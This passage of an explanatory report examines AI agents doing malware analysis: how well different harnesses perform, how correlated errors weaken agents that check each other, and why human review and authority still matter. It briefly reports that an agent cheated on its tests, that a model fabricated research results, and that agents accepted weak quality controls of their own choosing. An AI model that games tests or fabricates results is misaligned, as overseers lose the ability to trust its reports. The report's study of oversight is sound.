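| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 18.8 | 56.2 | 41 | $0.96 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 51.3 | 59.0 | 110 | $1.54 |

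The program analysis and the catalogue clearly prevented many unsupported claims. The Reviewer made little difference, though it accounted for nearly half the cost. Removing it added three false attributions and three correct ones on average, and the totals varied by about that much between runs.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the harness matters as well as the model. Their DeepSeek results strongly support this, since the same model was far less precise in Codex than in Malaika. But Malaika's advantage depends on the model, because with GPT-5.4 it was less precise than Codex and cost more. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found about twice as many techniques as Malaika at nearly five times the cost. An analyst might prefer Claude Code if they can check the results, and Malaika otherwise.

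The count of false attributions slightly overstates Malaika's errors, because the reference list describes malware families rather than individual samples. For one spyware app, Malaika made three attributions that weren't on the list, but one of them was a behaviour the app really had. Another was the kind of unsupported inference the system is supposed to prevent. Malaika inferred that the app captured what users typed because it asked for permission to draw over other apps, although no code captured typing. The Reviewer accepted this claim.

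Malaika's results varied less between repeated runs than those of most other systems. On a scale from 0% (identical answers) to 100% (no overlap), its runs differed by 39% on average, compared with 42% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 80% for Codex with GPT-5.4.

None of these measures counts how often an Explorer changed its conclusion after a Reviewer objected. Malaika also cancels the remaining analyses as soon as the Reviewer has accepted five malicious findings. This saves money, but the unexamined code may contain evidence against an accepted finding.

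### Working rules for analysts

An analyst can also reduce errors without building a new system. Zeltser's advice for working with agents includes five rules that bear on revision:

1. Describe the sample neutrally, so that the agent doesn't adopt a verdict from the request.
2. If you have a theory, ask for alternatives and for a way to test each one.
3. Make the agent cite the tool output behind each finding, then check that this output is really in the log.
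4. For a fresh view, start a new session that contains only the findings you want the agent to consider.
5. When a claim turns out to be wrong, have the agent drop it and recheck whatever relied on it.

These rules come from practical experience, and nobody has tested them as a set. Experiments on code review provide some evidence about three of them.

**Neutral descriptions.** In a study by Shahriar and colleagues, cited in Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool* (2026), all eight models were susceptible to cues such as a note that an earlier analysis had marked some code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". These cues mostly changed how readily the models reported a problem, not how well they distinguished good code from bad. Neutral wording may therefore remove a bias without making the models better at telling the two apart. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) points out that a cue that arouses suspicion,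 such as code coming from a first-time contributor, could help a model find more vulnerabilities.

Citing tool output exposes any output that the agent made up, but real output can also be wrong. Liu and Gao tested how wrong output affects eleven model configurations, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They gave the models notes from an analysis tool and falsified some of the notes. When a note described a missing safety check as present, the share of real vulnerabilities that models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. Accuracy never fell significantly when a note described an existing check as missing, because the models looked for the check and often found it.

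An analyst should be especially careful with reassuring output, such as "no network functions found". Telling the models to distrust the notes didn't reliably help, and the most promising instruction failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new examples. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate call and show the model which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

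**Fresh sessions.** In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session, without access to the conversation that produced the work, had an F1 score of 28.6%. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, so a fresh session was clearly better for a second review. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the fresh session.

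The fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors, and about two thirds of its objections matched none of them. Some of these may have pointed to real flaws that Song hadn't planted, but an agent that accepted every objection would probably over-correct. Song excluded one set of reviews because he couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output, and the other reviews are unverified. The method requires one extra session.

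No experiment has tested the rule about rechecking dependent claims. The completed fast16 runs involved project-scale recovery, which is similar but larger, so they don't show how much a simple instruction would help.

### Which method for which failure?

| Failure | Method that addresses it | Evidence that it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool displays something false | Comparing tools | A few examples | Errors that all the tools share, and misreadings by the model |
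| The agent doesn't return to an early verdict | Agentic Interpretation | A worked example only | Evidence that later proves wrong, unless the harness allows downward revision |
| A claim goes further than the code supports | Malaika's grounding | Tests on 255 apps, and on 20 for techniques | Evidence against a finding that the Reviewer has already accepted |
| Wording or earlier work influences the verdict | Neutral descriptions, fresh sessions | Experiments on code and document review | Misleading features of the sample itself |
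| A correction doesn't reach dependent claims | Zeltser's fifth rule, epochal recomputation | None | Dependencies that nobody recorded |

The methods are compatible, and some would work better together. For example, if the agents in SentinelOne's system recorded which claims depended on each tool's output, then when the orchestrator rejected an artefact, it could find every claim that needed rechecking.

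### Do checking agents make independent mistakes?

The Gauntlet, Malaika's Reviewer and fresh sessions all rely on one agent to notice another's mistakes. This works best when the two agents tend to make different mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making business systems more reliable, assumes that separate runs of the same model make mistakes independently because they use different random seeds.

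Suppose that each of two agents is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the second will be wrong on only 10% of the questions that the first gets wrong. If the errors have correlation ρ, the figure is

e + ρ(1 − e)

where e is the error rate. With ρ = 0.6, the second agent is also wrong on 64% of the first agent's mistakes.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for at least one kind of task. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) compared three models from different developers on questions about whether some event had happened. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. A vote among the three would have raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points if the errors had been independent, but the actual gain was only 1 point. The models typically failed together because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete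 or misleading.

Running agents with different random seeds doesn't remove the errors they share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated the random part of each model's errors from the part that recurs in every run. The random parts were almost uncorrelated, as *The Six Sigma Agent* assumes, but the recurring part was so large that a team of 30 agents typically had an error only 1% to 2% smaller than a single agent's. Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions, in the same direction.

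Adding agents therefore has limited value. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent agents a group of N is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, four agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to less than 1.7. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit and recommends examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their votes.

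Agents that get a question wrong may agree on the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Using models from different developers may make revision somewhat more reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference in shared error between models of the same family and other models. In both papers, the errors of models from different developers were far from independent.

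None of these tests used malware, so 0.6 is only a rough guide. Liu and Gao's experiment most closely resembles agents sharing a decompiler. In it, false assurances from the same tool pushed models from several vendors towards the same wrong verdict, which suggests that changing the model offers limited protection against a tool's mistake.

SentinelOne's system does the opposite by changing the tool and keeping the model family. This is a sensible way to catch tool artefacts, which make up most of its published examples. It offers less protection if Claude misinterprets something that all four tools display correctly. The agents also read each other's claims, so they wouldn't be independent even with different models. SentinelOne acknowledges this and describes the result as a chain of evidence rather than a set of independent votes.

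A second agent can still be useful if it can check the first one's reasons. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out, an agent that gets a step right can give the others an argument they can verify. For example, anyone who knows where the disguised strings in WizardUpdate are can try to decode them. Decoding them or reading the raw bytes is a stronger check than asking another agent whether it agrees, because the result depends on the sample.

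A security team could measure the correlation between its own agents' errors by giving two agents the same samples, for which it already knows the correct analysis. If each agent were wrong on 10% of 200 samples, both would be wrong on about two samples if their errors were independent, and on about 13 if the correlation were 0.6.

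## What do people still have to decide and check?

People supervised every run of the fast16 benchmark, including the three that GPT-5.6 Sol finished. According to Red Sky Alliance's repost, the operators set the objective, controlled when the agent received new evidence, exposed important blind spots, decided what counted as good work, and made the final decision about publication. SentinelLABS concluded that "senior reverse engineers remain essential", in the words of a SecurityWeek story that Brownie2019 posted.

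How long operators remain essential depends on why they are needed. A more accurate agent would leave them fewer mistakes to catch, but they would still have to decide whether to publish an accusation.

### What the operators contributed

An agent can check whether its work meets an objective, but not whether someone chose the right objective. That choice determines which mistakes matter. Suppose an engineering institute finds fast16 on its computers. If the institute only wants to remove the malware, the rootkit verdict is nearly good enough, because the staff would delete the same driver either way. If it wants to know what damage the malware did, the same verdict is a serious mistake, because nobody would think to repeat the simulations.

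The operators also held back the public reports on fast16 until stage 6. By then the agent had its own account of the malware, so any agreement with the published accounts was some evidence for both. An agent that reads the reports first can't make its account independent of them by checking its work later. Releasing evidence in stages is mostly specific to the benchmark, since nobody in a new investigation has the next batch ready. But someone still has to obtain evidence, and that may require money or permission. SentinelLABS itself lacked a relevant version of AUTODYN.

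Operators found gaps in the agent's analysis by asking questions it had not addressed. An agent's own tests check only for the mistakes they were written to detect, so a verification suite could report "no failures" on a wrong conclusion. However, these operators had already investigated fast16 and knew where an analyst was likely to go wrong. Someone supervising an agent on an unknown sample would lack that knowledge, so the benchmark may overstate how much a supervisor would contribute in such cases.

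An agent that sets its own quality standard can pass by setting a low one. Even in the strongest runs, agents accepted weak quality controls. Agents may also take shortcuts deliberately. METR caught Sol cheating on its tests, and according to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results". If operators approve each database before the next stage begins, the agent has to meet a standard it can't lower.

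The decision to publish a report determines who makes its claims in public, though it doesn't make the report more accurate. SecurityWeek reported that the United States may have developed fast16 and used it against Iran's nuclear program. A company that publishes research supporting such a suspicion has to defend it to customers, governments and other researchers.

The agents did most of the remaining work. In the strongest runs, they could maintain and repair a large set of files over several days, while weaker models were better suited to explaining a function or drafting a section. Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro write that one expert who supervises such agents can produce more by every measure SentinelLABS tracks, but they give no figures.

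### Two arguments for human oversight

The *reliability argument* is that people should check agents' work because agents make mistakes. It has three premises:

1. Agents make mistakes often enough to matter.
2. Reviewers catch a useful share of these mistakes and don't introduce too many of their own.
3. The benefit is worth the reviewers' time.

The evidence for the first premise of the reliability argument is strong today. But that premise concerns current systems, which are changing quickly, as the rise in SRE-Bench scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows. The evidence for the second premise is much weaker, though people who make the argument often take that premise for granted.

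The *authority argument* is that evidence cannot settle some decisions in an investigation because they are not questions of fact. These include the purpose of the investigation, the acceptable risk of error, and who is responsible for an accusation. The argument would apply even to an agent that never misread a file.

The premise is easiest to see for the risk of error. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, A the harm of publishing it if it is false, and B the harm of withholding it if it is true. Publishing has an expected harm of (1 − p)A and withholding has one of pB, so publishing is better when

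p > A / (A + B)

If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the investigator should publish an accusation only when more than 90% sure it is correct. Blocking a harmless file usually does much less harm than letting malware run. If it does a ninth as much, the investigator should quarantine a suspicious file when more than 10% sure it is malware. An agent that is 50% sure in both cases should therefore quarantine the file and accuse nobody. The malware sample is evidence about these probabilities, but not about how harmful it would be to accuse the wrong country.

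People can make many of these decisions in advance and leave the agent to apply them, so they don't have to decide every case themselves.

#### What people can delegate in advance

An operator can state the purpose of routine work beforehand, for instance "find out whether this is a variant of known malware and list the servers it contacts". This works less well when a discovery changes which questions are worth asking. For example, someone opening svcmgmt.exe for the first time could not have known to ask which engineering program it sabotaged. The operator could tell the agent to stop and ask when it finds something outside its instructions, but the agent may not recognise that it has, for instance if it concludes that the file is a rootkit and looks no further.

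An organisation can fairly easily let an agent decide whether a risk of error is acceptable, by setting a threshold for each kind of action. But this is only safe if the agent's probabilities are roughly right. If an agent is right 60% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure, it will break the organisation's rule while appearing to follow it.

Accountability is the hardest of the three to hand over. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, write that security professionals, even if they are some distance from the work, will ultimately be responsible for the results of AI tools. They don't argue for this, but it is plausible. If an organisation lets an agent publish automatically and the agent accuses an innocent company, that company will demand a correction from the organisation.

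A person can be responsible for a claim without having checked it. Newspaper publishers, for example, answer for articles they have never read. If an agent were more accurate than any available reviewer, whoever publishes its claims might sensibly skip the review. They would still need the power to withdraw a claim and a record of the evidence so that they could respond to challenges.

The authority argument therefore supports having people set an investigation's terms and decide on unusual or irreversible actions, but it gives little support to having them reread every finding. The case for rereading depends on the reliability argument, which holds only if review works.

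### Problems with relying on review

Most human reverse engineers also mistook fast16 for a rootkit when they first saw it. A reviewer with an hour to spend on an agent's report would probably have made the same mistake and approved the wrong verdict. SentinelLABS's researchers corrected the mistake, but Kamluk's analysis took three weeks.

Review is also slow. Raff and colleagues compare malware analysts, who may need hours or weeks to analyze one file in detail, with radiologists, who read a scan in one to 16 minutes. They also describe a demonstration in which Cisco's agents analyzed a fairly simple sample in 46 minutes. At that rate, one system could produce about 31 reports a day. If an expert needed a full working day to redo each analysis, an organisation would need 31 experts to keep up.

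Raff and colleagues suggest sending simple cases to AI and difficult ones to people. This makes sense for a team with a large backlog, but someone or something has to recognise the difficult cases. fast16 looks like an ordinary Windows service from the outside, so it could easily have been sent to AI as a simple case.

Raff and colleagues note that even skilled analysts sometimes disagree about whether a file is malicious, so a reviewer who overrules an agent may replace a correct conclusion with a wrong one.

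### Do people notice a tool's mistakes?

In July 2026, Help Net Security reported two claims by Raff and colleagues that are not fully supported by the studies they cite. The first is that security professionals with generative AI did no better than beginners without it and struggled to catch its mistakes. Raff and colleagues cite one earlier study for this, and it doesn't support the claim. The second is that teaching people about the risks of AI does not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The one study cited for this supports only a weaker claim.

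#### Professionals and beginners

The comparison comes from *I'm trying to learn…and I'm shooting myself in the foot* (Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 beginners attempting 51 exercises between April 2023 and April 2024. Each participant had an hour to find and exploit a weakness in a small program, with the source code available and a hint every ten minutes. The researchers excluded anyone with much experience of such exercises, so the study can't compare beginners with professionals. They also didn't assign some participants to use AI and others to work without it.

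Twelve participants chose to use a language model, and they often failed to notice when it was wrong. One asked a model to convert the hexadecimal value 0x61616168 into text. The model answered "aahh" instead of "aaah", so the participant used the wrong position in memory. But seven participants discarded valid answers because they feared the model had invented them. Another participant got a model to solve the whole exercise and then couldn't properly explain why the solution worked.

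These are useful examples of both too much trust and too little. But they involve beginners using early chatbots, so they are weak evidence of whether an experienced analyst would catch a current agent's mistakes.

*Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, compared experts with novices. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work by 24 experts and 24 novices analyzing two programs modeled on real software, and logged 1,517 queries to language models. With a model's help, novices understood the programs about twice as fast, which brought them up to the experts' level, while experts hardly improved. Most of the novices' gain came from the model's summaries of functions.

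This is nearly the reverse of the July claim, since novices were the ones who benefited from AI. It also suggests that a team can't use the speed of an analyst's AI-assisted work to judge how well that analyst can review. A novice who matches an expert's pace by reading summaries may not be able to tell when a summary is wrong. The study is only partly relevant to current agents. According to the survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), the study's default model was GPT-4o, which answered questions about decompiled code while a person did the investigating.

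#### Automation bias

For the claim about teaching, Raff and colleagues cite Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*. In this experiment, 175 adults looked at pictures and decided which of two similar animals they showed, or which of two crowds was larger. On some questions they saw a recommendation from a real image-recognition model. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

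| | Animals, no advice | Animals, with advice | Crowds, no advice | Crowds, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the model was right | 59.4 | 90.7 | 72.3 | 90.4 |
| Questions where the model was wrong | 58.0 | 21.9 | 71.4 | 35.4 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both tasks. Many people gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

Suresh and colleagues gave participants a test of mathematics, logic and machine learning, and on some questions offered short videos about the model's design, training data, accuracy and confidence in its answer. The videos made people follow the model's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Knowledge of mathematics and machine learning seemed to help. The 19 participants who scored well in both resisted wrong advice better than most other groups, though they still often followed it. Nobody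 received any training, including on the risks of AI, so we can't tell whether training would have had the same effect.

Like an agent that over-corrects, a reviewer can make things worse. A reviewer who catches a share r of the tool's mistakes, but wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers, improves on the tool only if its error rate e satisfies

e > f / (f + r)

In the animal task, participants rejected 21.9% of wrong recommendations and 9.3% of correct ones. At those rates, rejecting advice helps on average only if the model is wrong more than 30% of the time. In the crowd task, the threshold is 21%. The animal model was wrong on 11% to 28% of the images in the researchers' own checks, so people who kept rejecting its advice at the same rates would have done better on average to accept every recommendation.

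Malware reviewers have more to work with than a picture and a recommendation. They can open the file, run a tool or ask for the evidence, so their r may be much higher. They may also care more about missed errors than about needless corrections, which would make review worthwhile at a lower error rate. But nobody has measured r and f for people who review agents' malware reports, so we can't say at what error rate a typical reviewer would stop being useful, though it could happen well before agents become perfect.

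### What practitioners do

In G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst with 11 years of experience describes being outpaced by a novice. Someone in an online chat group had asked for help with unpacking a malware sample. After half an hour, the analyst had reached the second stage and posted a hint. Ten seconds later, a much less experienced person posted a script that unpacked every stage, which AI had helped them write. (The novice may have started earlier, so the race was not necessarily a fair one.)

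An analyst who had disliked language models until then built a test lab. Analyzing one sample and writing a decryption script for it had previously taken about six hours. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working script for it in 30 minutes. The analyst allows another hour to check the script and adapt it to similar samples, which would save five of the six hours of expert time. Checking was probably easier than usual because the analyst already knew the answer.

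Agents could also search more widely than a person. In an application of about ten thousand files, an agent found a leftover file path containing the project's name. The analyst had missed it when examining the application in detail a year earlier, and thinks there was little chance of finding it by hand.

The analyst still doesn't trust the agents' reports or their verdicts. Mistakes remained in the reports after repeated verification. When the models had access to other companies' antivirus results, they based their verdicts mostly on those. This is a serious weakness at G DATA, where analysts receive the samples that automated scanners have failed on. Forbidding the models to use such results for a verdict only partly helped.

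Lindsay Kaye, vice president of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, says in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* that her team has a stricter rule and can't share AI output until a person has confirmed its conclusions. The reviewer also considers whether the team has relevant information that the model lacks. Her team mostly uses AI to summarize collected information, extract technical details from reports and answer questions about criminal forums.

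Kaye's rule protects against a model that is convincing but wrong, and it lets people add missing context. It also takes more work as investigations grow. Kaye says the advertising fraud campaigns her team investigates used to involve tens of apps and now involve hundreds, because AI has made apps easier to produce. A team that confirms every conclusion must hire more reviewers or spend less time on each conclusion, unless it can group similar apps.

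The two practitioners agree that a person should check the conclusions, and the G DATA analyst adds that some outputs take much less work to check than others. Neither gives figures for how many mistakes their reviews catch or miss, so their accounts are better evidence of what careful teams do than of how well those reviews work.

### Which checks repay an expert's time?

A check is worth more when the claim is likely to be wrong, a mistake would do a lot of harm, and the check would reveal the mistake. It is worth less the longer it takes. Rereading a well-written report to see whether it sounds right is therefore a poor use of an expert's time, because a wrong report may sound just as good.

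Scripts are usually the best thing to check first. To check an unpacking script, the analyst reads it briefly to make sure it doesn't just print an invented answer, then runs it on the sample. One successful run can confirm where the malware hid its second stage, how it encrypted that stage, and how the two stages are related. G DATA's analyst therefore tells agents to save such scripts as files and to list in each report the steps a person would take to verify it.

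An expert should next check the details that other people will act on directly, such as server addresses and file hashes. Agents often get these wrong, but the expert can compare an address with the sample's raw bytes in a minute or two. The expert should spend more time on claims that something is absent, checking whether the tool could have found it.

Claims that support many others are worth checking before the agent builds on them. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check takes an hour and always finds the mistake, and each conclusion based on the claim would take two hours to redo. If one conclusion depends on the claim, the check saves an average of 0.2 hours of rework, which isn't enough to justify it. If ten do, it saves an average of two hours. The approval of databases in stage 1 of the fast16 benchmark comes at a good time, because a mistaken verdict takes much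 less work to correct then than after the agent has named hundreds of functions and drafted a report.

An expert deciding what the malware is for should look at the decisive evidence before reading the agent's explanation. Suresh and colleagues' participants did much better on the misleading questions when they saw no advice, so an expert may also judge better before seeing the agent's answer. The expert can then ask what the agent's theory fails to explain. With fast16, a reviewer who had only the rule table and the driver's code might have asked why a rootkit needed 101 patterns of other programs' instructions. No one has tested this order of work on malware reports. Looking at the evidence first takes longer than reading a summary, so it makes most sense for accusations and other claims that are hard to take back.

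An expert can't check everything else, but can check a random sample. If 30 randomly chosen claims are all correct, the agent's error rate for such claims is probably below 10%, because an agent with a 10% error rate would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time. A team that records these results can review routine claims less as the agent improves, and will notice if a new model or harness makes it worse. A sample can easily miss rare mistakes, so the team should still check every accusation individually.
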